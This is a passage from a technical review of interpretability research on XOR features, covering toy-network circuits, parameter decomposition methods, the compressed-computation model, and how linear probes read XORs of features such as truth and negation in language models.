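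Adler and colleagues extracted the complete computation from the weights in two cases, ORs of ANDs without negation and the vision task. The first case excludes XOR, which needs negation because it is (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂). Nearly all of their networks are small, have one hidden layer and compute Boolean functions. Their results on more complex networks are preliminary.

In circuit A, the signs are enough to identify the XOR:

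| Neuron | Sign of weight on x₁ | Sign of weight on x₂ | Sign of output weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x₁ + x₂) | + | + | + |
| relu(−x₁ − x₂) | − | − | + |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | + | − | − |
| relu(x₂ − x₁) | − | + | − |

Each output sign is the product of the two input signs. If the network outputs x₁ instead, the output signs follow the first column.

The signs of the weights in the counting circuit do not determine which function it computes. With n = x₁ + x₂ for inputs of 0 and 1, the network relu(n) − c·relu(n − 1) outputs 0, 1 and 2 − c for n = 0, 1 and 2. This is XOR when c = 2 and OR when c = 1, so the two networks differ only in the size of one weight.

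### Splitting the weights into parts

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which learns a set of parts, each with as many parameters as the whole network. The parts must add up to the network's weights, a small number of them must reproduce the output for any given input, and each must be simple, meaning that its weight matrices have low rank. A rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, reads its input along one direction and writes along another.

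Braun and colleagues first tested APD on the toy model of superposition, a network that compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions, which works if few features are active at a time. They took the correct answer to be one part per input, made up of the weights that carry that input. The parts APD found pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two parts.

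APD works only for a narrow range of settings and requires knowing in advance how many parts an input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces it with SPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one parts. SPD trains small networks to predict how important each part is for a given input. It scales down the parts by random amounts, within limits set by their predicted importance, and checks that the output stays the same. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD recovers the correct parts in all of APD's toy models without shrinking them, and in two harder models on which APD failed. They still had to group the rank-one parts into full mechanisms, which was easy only because they already knew the right groups.

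*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a version called VPD. It adds an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the combination of permitted ablations that most damages the output. A part counts as unimportant only if none of these combinations damages the output.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the effect of this stricter rule with a toy network that combines five components by XOR. One component is x₂, two are copies of x₁, and two are copies of x₁ XOR x₂. Both pairs cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing all four cancelling components at once does not change the output, so they would be excluded under a lenient test. But removing just one copy of x₁ XOR x₂ changes the output to x₁. Under the strict rule all five components matter, so the decomposition includes both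 copies of x₁ XOR x₂ even though together they have no net effect on the output.

Circuit A shows how much the answer depends on the penalties. Its first-layer weights split into rank-one parts in at least three ways:

| Split | Parts | Parts in use for a typical input |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron | 4 | 2 |
| By diagonal, \|x₁ + x₂\| and \|x₁ − x₂\| | 2 | 2 |
| By input, everything that reads x₁ and everything that reads x₂ | 2 | 2 |

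Counting the parts in use does not distinguish the split by neuron from the split by diagonal. In the split by diagonal, each part does one job when its input is positive and another when it is negative. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports signs of the same failure in some of its decompositions, where one part served two unrelated computations. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of inputs on which a part is in use. For 1,000 inputs, this penalty is about 17.9 for the split by neuron and 19.9 for the split by diagonal.

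The split by input scores even better. At (2, 1), circuit A outputs the smaller magnitude, 1, so the part that reads x₁ can be halved without changing the output and gets an importance of only ½. If the penalty is proportional to importance, the total on the uniform square is about 14.3. VPD's criteria therefore favour a first-layer decomposition that lists the two inputs but doesn't show how the layer combines them. The output weights would still reveal the XOR direction. This calculation assumes the ideal solution, and an actual training run might reach a different one.

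Goodfire applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 parts that were ever in use, with 205 in use on average at each position in the text. Nobody knows the correct parts of this model, so the test is how little its output changes when an adversary chooses the ablations. The difference between the ablated and original outputs, where 0 means identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the decomposition somewhat robust to the shorter search and not at all robust to the longer one, though it also argues that complete robustness may not be desirable.

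In superposition, features overlap in a layer, so the weights between them include interference as well as the intended computation. A test on a toy network where the interference is known could settle whether parameter decomposition separates the two, but according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), no one has yet run one.

### The compressed-computation model

To test APD on a harder case, Braun and colleagues wanted a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, which is called computation in superposition. They trained 50 ReLU neurons to compute relu(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. A skip connection carried the inputs to the output, where the target was xᵢ + relu(xᵢ).

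The obvious solution gives 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignores the other 50. Its mean squared error for active inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached an error of about 0.06 and seemed to treat all 100 inputs alike. APD found a part for each input that used the same neurons as the network did for that input, although some parts also partly computed the function for a second input. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" because they suspected that it might differ from computation in superposition, but they could not determine whether it did.

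Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the low error to the skip connection. Each input travelled along a random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Such directions are only nearly perpendicular, so a few per cent of every input leaked into each of the other outputs. The target contained no leakage, which gave the neurons a second job, cancelling it. Their task was really

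relu(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M describes the correction.

Bhagat and colleagues varied the two terms separately. The network's advantage over the obvious solution grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed M. The neurons' directions lay mostly among the 50 leading directions of M. A network built from M alone, without training, also beat earlier baselines but did not match the trained one. The trained network's advantage came from the leakage, not from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

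Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published a repair in July 2026, in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the skip connection, which eliminates M, but the network then learned 50 functions and ignored the rest. So they also replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight. Suppose a network can either get one function right and the other wrong by 1, or get both wrong by 0.8. The squared errors total 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, which favours ignoring a function. The fourth powers total 1 and 0.82, which favours learning both partially.

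With this loss, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried had the same effect. The obvious solution has about 28 times the trained network's loss. Each input activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codes, much as in the theory of Adler and colleagues. To check that the codes identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's code. The network's strongest output was then always the one for the second input. Given the codes, weights described by three numbers come within 13% of the trained network's loss. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't fully explain the remaining variation in the weights, and they leave tests of decomposition methods on this network to future work. *Near-Floor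 Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives the same account of the original model and its repair.

Heimersheim is an author of the paper that introduced the model, the paper that found its flaw and the paper that fixed it. Other work has continued to use the original model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (July 2026) validates a faster form of parameter decomposition on it and recovers exactly the three targeted parts. This is evidence that the method can isolate the weights serving a chosen input, but not that it can untangle computation in superposition, because the original model doesn't contain any.

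A network's mechanism must be checked before the network is used to test tools. The trained network's low error and equal treatment of all inputs had looked like proof of the intended mechanism, and only removing the suspected alternative, M, showed otherwise. The two-detector network showed that trained XOR networks need the same check before anyone faults a tool for not finding an intermediate XOR.

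## XOR features in language models

Language models can contain linearly readable XORs of features that have no apparent connection to each other, such as who is speaking and whether the sentence contains "not". Producing the XOR helped the toy networks with their training task, but it doesn't seem to help language models with theirs. Either the model computes many combinations it never needs, or a readable XOR can arise without serving any purpose. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that the researcher Sam Marks reported in January 2024. *Compressed Computation* later offered an explanation for the results.

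### A dispute about probes without labels

The experiments grew out of a disagreement about contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to train a probe for truth without labels. The probe receives pairs of inputs with opposite truth values, such as the same question answered "yes" and "no", and learns to give them probabilities that add up to one (Schouten and Bloem, 2025, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*).

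Truth meets this condition, but so do other features. Let q be +1 if the answer given is "yes" and −1 if it is "no", and let s be +1 if "yes" is correct and −1 otherwise. The answer is true when q·s = +1. Suppose the prompt also contains an irrelevant word, and let k be +1 if the word is "banana" and −1 if it is "shed". Within a pair, q flips while s and k stay the same, so q·s and q·k also flip.

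CCS removes q, the answer, by subtracting the average "yes" activation from the activation for each "yes" input, and doing the same for "no". The two products remain because each averages zero within both groups. If the model represents q·k, the XOR of the answer and the irrelevant word, CCS can therefore find q·k instead of truth.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind used this argument to explain experiments in which CCS had picked up such words. He thought the model represented the XOR linearly in that setting, and guessed that XORs were common in neural networks. If a layer has separate directions for a, b and their product ab, later layers can compute any yes-or-no function of a and b with a weighted sum. For example, AND is ½(a + b + ab − 1). Marks found Shah's claim absurd and ran an experiment to refute it.

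### Alice, Bob and "not"

Marks used about 1,500 statements on the locations of cities and the negation of each. He put "Alice:" in front of half the statements and "Bob:" in front of the rest, giving each statement and its negation the same name. A typical input was "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela."

He ran these statements through Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-13B and recorded the 5,120 activations at layer 14 for the final full stop. He then fitted probes to 80% of the statements and tested them on the remaining 20%.

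On those statements, the probe for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" was perfect or nearly perfect. The four combinations were equally common, so a probe that could read only the two separate features would reach 75%. Marks got the same result with the name at the end, and with random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed". When he subtracted the averages of the affirmative and negated statements, "not" was no longer readable but its XOR with "Alice" still was, as Shah's argument requires.

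The XOR was much less prominent than the features it combines. Marks used principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the activations vary along them. "Not" appeared along the first direction and the speaker along the third, but the XOR became visible only from about the sixth onward.

As a control, he shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the model. This erased what the model had learned but kept the distribution of weight sizes. The speaker and "not" remained readable, because each word still had its own fixed embedding. The probe for their XOR did not exceed 75% accuracy, so random weights alone do not explain the result.

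Some probes in this control scored below 50%, which made other researchers suspicious. The likely cause was how Marks had split a small, balanced data set. If most statements about India in the training set happen to be true, most of those in the test set must be false. He repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs based on random text to check this explanation.

The shuffled model also does not rule out that the XOR in LLaMA is a by-product of how training stores the features it combines. Fabien Roger passed random vectors of −1 and +1 through ten untrained ReLU blocks with skip connections. The XOR of two inputs was readable when the vector contained many copies of each, but not when each appeared once. Training may also store features redundantly, and shuffling the weights would then destroy this redundancy.

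Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. One researcher used an unnamed internal model and 100,000 Amazon reviews, again with "Alice" or "Bob" in front. Probes predicted the speaker and the sentiment with over 90% accuracy, but their XOR with at most 75%, depending on the layer. This is at most a few points above the linear baseline, which is 70% if sentiment can be predicted with 90% accuracy. For one speaker the XOR follows sentiment, so a linear rule gets 90%, and for the other it can do no better than a constant answer, which gets 50%. Another group studied Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, and found XOR probe accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training.

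No one appears to have published a repeat of Marks's test with unrelated features on a newer model, so the evidence for arbitrary XORs is almost three years old and comes mainly from one model.

### Why probes should fail, and why they often work

Marks argued that readable XORs ought to stop probes from working on new kinds of data. Let a be the feature of interest and b an unrelated one, both −1 or +1, and let a layer store a, b and ab along three perpendicular directions with equal strength. The four possible inputs then lie at four of the eight corners of a cube:

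(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

If a probe for a is trained only on data in which b is −1, the training points are (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The direction from the second point to the first is (1, 0, −1), up to scale, so the probe computes a − ab. This equals 2a when b is −1, so the probe is right, but it equals zero when b is +1, so the probe does no better than chance.

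The feature b could be anything that never varies in the training data, such as the topic of the text. Unlike the shortcut in the earlier experiment, b does not correlate with the label, because it is constant, but a XOR b does. To avoid the problem, an experimenter would have to vary every feature that the model represents.

Marks also pointed out that there could be a very large number of XORs. Twenty features have more than a million XORs of two or more features. Even if the model stored only pairwise XORs, 5,120 perpendicular directions would hold at most 100 features and their 4,950 XORs. Overlapping directions could hold more, but they would interfere with each other.

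Yet probes often work on new data. Marks's own truth probe, trained on statements that began with "Alice:", also worked on statements that began with "Bob:". Shah attributed this to the model representing basic features more strongly than their XORs.

A small calculation shows how much this helps. Let a have strength α and the XOR strength 1. The probe trained at b = −1 then computes a·(α² − b), which is a·(α² + 1) on the training data and a·(α² − 1) when b changes. The sign is still correct if α is greater than 1. With independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction, the accuracies are:

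| Strength of a relative to the XOR | Accuracy where b = −1, as in training | Accuracy where b = +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

A probe for a basic feature can therefore work well on new data even if a probe trained on the XOR can read it perfectly. Marks's experiment fits this account, since the XOR appeared only along principal components with less variance.

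Marks accepted that a difference in strength would reduce the problem, but asked what would cause the difference. Shah suggested two possible explanations. If XORs are by-products, they should get weaker as they combine more features, which would also limit their number. If some XORs are useful, they are probably less useful than the basic features, so training devotes less of the model's capacity to them.

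They also disagreed about whether the problem was new. Shah considered it an ordinary misleading correlation, because a and ab coincide in the training data. Marks agreed with that description, but thought nobody could balance a data set against arbitrary combinations of features. Experimenters may not need to balance their data this way if XORs are as weak as Shah expects.

### XORs that serve no purpose

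One proposed source of unneeded XORs is interference. Suppose the model writes feature a along a slightly different direction depending on b: d + e when b is +1 and d − e when b is −1. The activation then contains

a·(d + b·e) = a·d + ab·e.

The second term is the XOR of a and b along the direction e. It appears whenever one feature systematically changes how the network represents another, even if no part of the network is specialized to compute it. This could happen, for example, because both features depend on the same attention heads, which have a limited total amount of attention to distribute, or because some neurons respond to both features. If the change is small, so is e, which would explain why the XOR is weak.

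Marks favored a different explanation, in which a probe adds up many weak signals. A model may have a feature for "Michael Jordan" that is on only when the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. Other useful features may correlate slightly with some combination of "Alice" and "not". If a hundred features each predict the XOR with 58% accuracy and have independent Gaussian noise, their sum predicts it with almost 98% accuracy. But Marks thought it would be surprising if so many suitable features existed for two arbitrary words.

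Another suggestion was that early layers compute many combinations because the network has not yet computed which ones later layers will use. If so, unused XORs should be rarer in models trained to be sparse. Nobody in the debate tested any of these explanations on a language model.

*Compressed Computation* works out an example in its small network for the ANDs of all pairs of inputs. In the trained network, each neuron gives every input one of two weights. Representative values are 0.1, for about three quarters of the inputs, and −0.25 for the rest. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table gives their activations with a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, along with the total output weight that each class needs for a linear probe to read v₁ or the XOR:

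| Weights on v₁ and v₂ | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | To read v₁ | To read the XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 8/3 | 20/3 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −4 | 20/3 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8/3 | −40/3 |

(The paper prints the two middle weights for v₁ in the opposite order, which would read v₂ instead.)

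At (1, 0), for instance, the XOR probe gives 20/3 · 0.15 = 1, and at (1, 1) it gives 0. A probe can read both features exactly, but the XOR needs larger weights. If each class divides its total evenly among its neurons, the sum of squared weights is about 12.5 times larger for the XOR than for v₁, or 6.5 times if the probe can also add a constant. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it favours the basic feature.

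We can check this with the case that worried Marks, in which we fit a probe only on inputs where v₂ = 0. We choose the probe with the smallest sum of squared weights that outputs 0 when v₁ = 0 and 1 when v₁ = 1. When v₂ = 1, this probe outputs about 0.48 for v₁ = 0 and 1.35 for v₁ = 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it still classifies v₁ correctly in all four cases, though noise could easily push the 0.48 above the threshold.

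*Compressed Computation* notes that the preference for the basic feature can reverse for some proportions of the two weights if the penalty depends on absolute instead of squared weights. The network is also much simpler than a language model, since each input has its own coordinate and typically only three of 100 are on. A random first layer made the ANDs readable too, whereas shuffling LLaMA's weights left the XOR unreadable. The example therefore shows that useless XORs can arise, but not that LLaMA's arose this way.

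### Truth and negation

Some XORs are useful to a language model. To determine whether "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true, the model has to combine whether Oslo is in Venezuela with the presence of the word "not". Let c be +1 if the claim without "not" is true and −1 if it is false, and let p, the polarity, be +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The truth of the whole sentence is τ = c·p, the same product of signs as in the toy task.

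Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, studied this combination to explain why lie detectors trained on affirmative sentences fail on negated ones. They collected statements on six topics, added negated versions, and recorded activations at the last token. In LLaMA3-8B they used layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They approximated each activation as

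μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic and t_G and t_P are directions fitted to the data. This has the same form as the interference formula, with truth in the place of a and polarity in the place of b. Since τp = c, the direction t_P carries the truth of the claim before "not" is applied, and t_G carries the truth of the full sentence.

Bürger and colleagues tested each direction with the AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. Along t_G, the AUC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated sentences. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative sentences but close to 0 for negated ones, meaning that false negated statements usually scored higher than true ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns t_G + t_P, because it can't distinguish the two directions from those sentences alone. It fails on negated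 sentences, where truth lies along t_G − t_P.

They found a similar pair of directions in several versions of Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral. They also built a lie detector that separates t_G from t_P. It correctly classified about 94% of 104 unambiguous replies in role-playing scenarios, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. Schouten and Bloem later used a method based on contrasting pairs to find that truth and polarity share a subspace in Llama-2-7B.

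The failure on negated sentences was even clearer in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a truth direction to affirmative statements in this model. Its AUC was 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually ranked false negated statements above true ones.

The strength argument explains the reversal. In the cube example, a probe reverses when the XOR is stronger than the feature of interest. Here the product τp was stronger than the feature of interest, unlike the XOR of "Alice" and "not". The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine similarity of −0.415, so t_P is about 1.56 times as long as t_G if the two are perpendicular.

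Models may differ in this respect. Bürger and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, t_G matched the leading component of the truth-related variance and t_P matched the second. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer from affirmative to negated sentences depends more on the model than on the type of probe. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), earlier work found that truth directions transfer well across simple logical changes to a sentence, but less well to question-answering data such as MMLU.

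None of this shows which of the three features the model computes from the other two. Since τ = c·p implies c = τ·p and p = τ·c, each feature is the XOR of the other two. We call τ the computed one because we know what the words mean and what the model needs for its answer, neither of which we can learn from a probe.

Evidence about the computation has to come from studying how the model processes the sentence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that in early and middle layers, attention moves information about "not" to the position of the negated word. The model then constructs a representation of the negated meaning and moves it to the end of the sentence, while suppressing the original meaning. Late layers promote the matching answer. This supports the view that models compute negation. However, Bürger and colleagues left interventions along t_G and t_P to future work,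 so their experiments do not show that the model uses those directions.

### Readable steps that the output does not use

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) gives an example of the evidence for an XOR feature in a small transformer whose task requires it. The task, Rule 150, sets each cell in a row to the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. In two models with perfect accuracy on withheld cases, the neighbouring bits became partly readable after the first layer. The XOR could be read only at chance until the second layer, after which it could be read with 98.4% accuracy. Removing the second layer's output reduced the models' accuracy to zero.

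But this XOR is the answer, so any successful model must make it available to the output. Removing a whole layer also removes everything else the layer contributes. A more demanding case is one where the readable feature could plausibly be a step toward the answer.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number N in base B, where the input D gives the digit's position. For example, 255 in base 16 is FF, so both digits are 15. The textbook method is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down, and take the remainder after dividing by B.

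Linear probes found these quantities inside the models. At the position of D, a probe explained 96% of the variance in N/Bᴰ, compared with 50% for a linear rule on the raw inputs. The models appeared to follow the textbook method, although probes could already read some of the steps before training.

Darade and Thorat then changed what the output positions read from the position of D. They substituted activations from a run with a different N, a different B or a different D:

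| What differed in the other run | Original answer kept | Other run's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The only information at this position that affected the answer was D. If the output had read N/Bᴰ from here, changing N or B should also have affected it. The experiment rules out one route for the textbook method, and a wider search found that N, B and D mostly reached the output separately and combined there.

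Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, report a similar gap in pretrained language models. They used cross-layer transcoders to find which internal features contribute to a probe's score and which contribute to the model's next token. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe lowered its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score almost unchanged.

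The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe's features lowered the score from 41.9 to 29.8 and changed the next token in 25% of cases. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing them had almost no effect on the score or the next token. The next token is also a limited measure of whether the model uses a feature, since the feature may affect text the model writes much later. Palit and colleagues rely on transcoders to identify the features, but such tools can describe a circuit that differs from the real one, as they did on the hand-built XOR network.

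### Applying the test to a realistic model

Natural text is rarely as balanced as the toy task. Suppose "not" occurs in 10% of sentences and, independently, Alice is the speaker in half of all sentences. A linear rule can get three of the four combinations right and miss only the fourth, which occurs in 5% of sentences, so the linear baseline is 95%. An XOR probe with 94% accuracy would then be no evidence of a non-linear step. Marks avoided this problem by balancing his data, but researchers who take sentences from ordinary text have to recalculate the baseline.

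Language models also represent many features with the same neurons. In the pairwise-AND network of *Compressed Computation*, every neuron contributes to every output, so no small group of neurons is responsible for a particular pair. Sharing neurons makes accidental XORs more likely, so a readable XOR is weaker evidence that the model computes it for a purpose. It also makes interventions harder to interpret, because a change along the XOR direction may alter features that overlap with it.

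Because of skip connections, an XOR readable at layer 14 may have appeared much earlier and have had no effect since. Skip connections can also mix inputs by themselves, as in the toy model where Bhagat and colleagues traced an apparent computation to leakage. A researcher therefore has to compare layers and intervene on what a later layer receives, as well as probe one point in the residual stream.

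Testing a transformer also requires choosing a token position. In a small network with one list of inputs, every neuron belongs to the same calculation, but a transformer has activations at every token, and later tokens may read only part of them through attention. Darade and Thorat's experiment gave a clear answer because they replaced only what the output read from D. Position matters for probes too. When Vicidomini recorded activations at the answer word itself, probes for truth had an average AUC of 0.534 across six models before the first layer. At the full stop after it, where both sentences of a pair have the same token, the AUC was 0.5.

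The largest difference from the toy task is that nobody has a full list of a language model's features. The toy task is built from two known features, x₁ and x₂, but in a language model a researcher chooses two human concepts and tests their XOR, which may be a basic feature of the model under another description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that evidence for a linear representation of one feature does not carry over to another. It also describes features that do not lie along a single direction, such as the days of the week, which models can arrange in a circle.

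This uncertainty also limits causal tests. For the positive control, we could predict exactly how the output should change when we flip the XOR. We can't make such a prediction for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", because nobody has proposed an output that depends on it. If flipping it changed nothing, the model might not use the feature, or we might have measured the wrong output.
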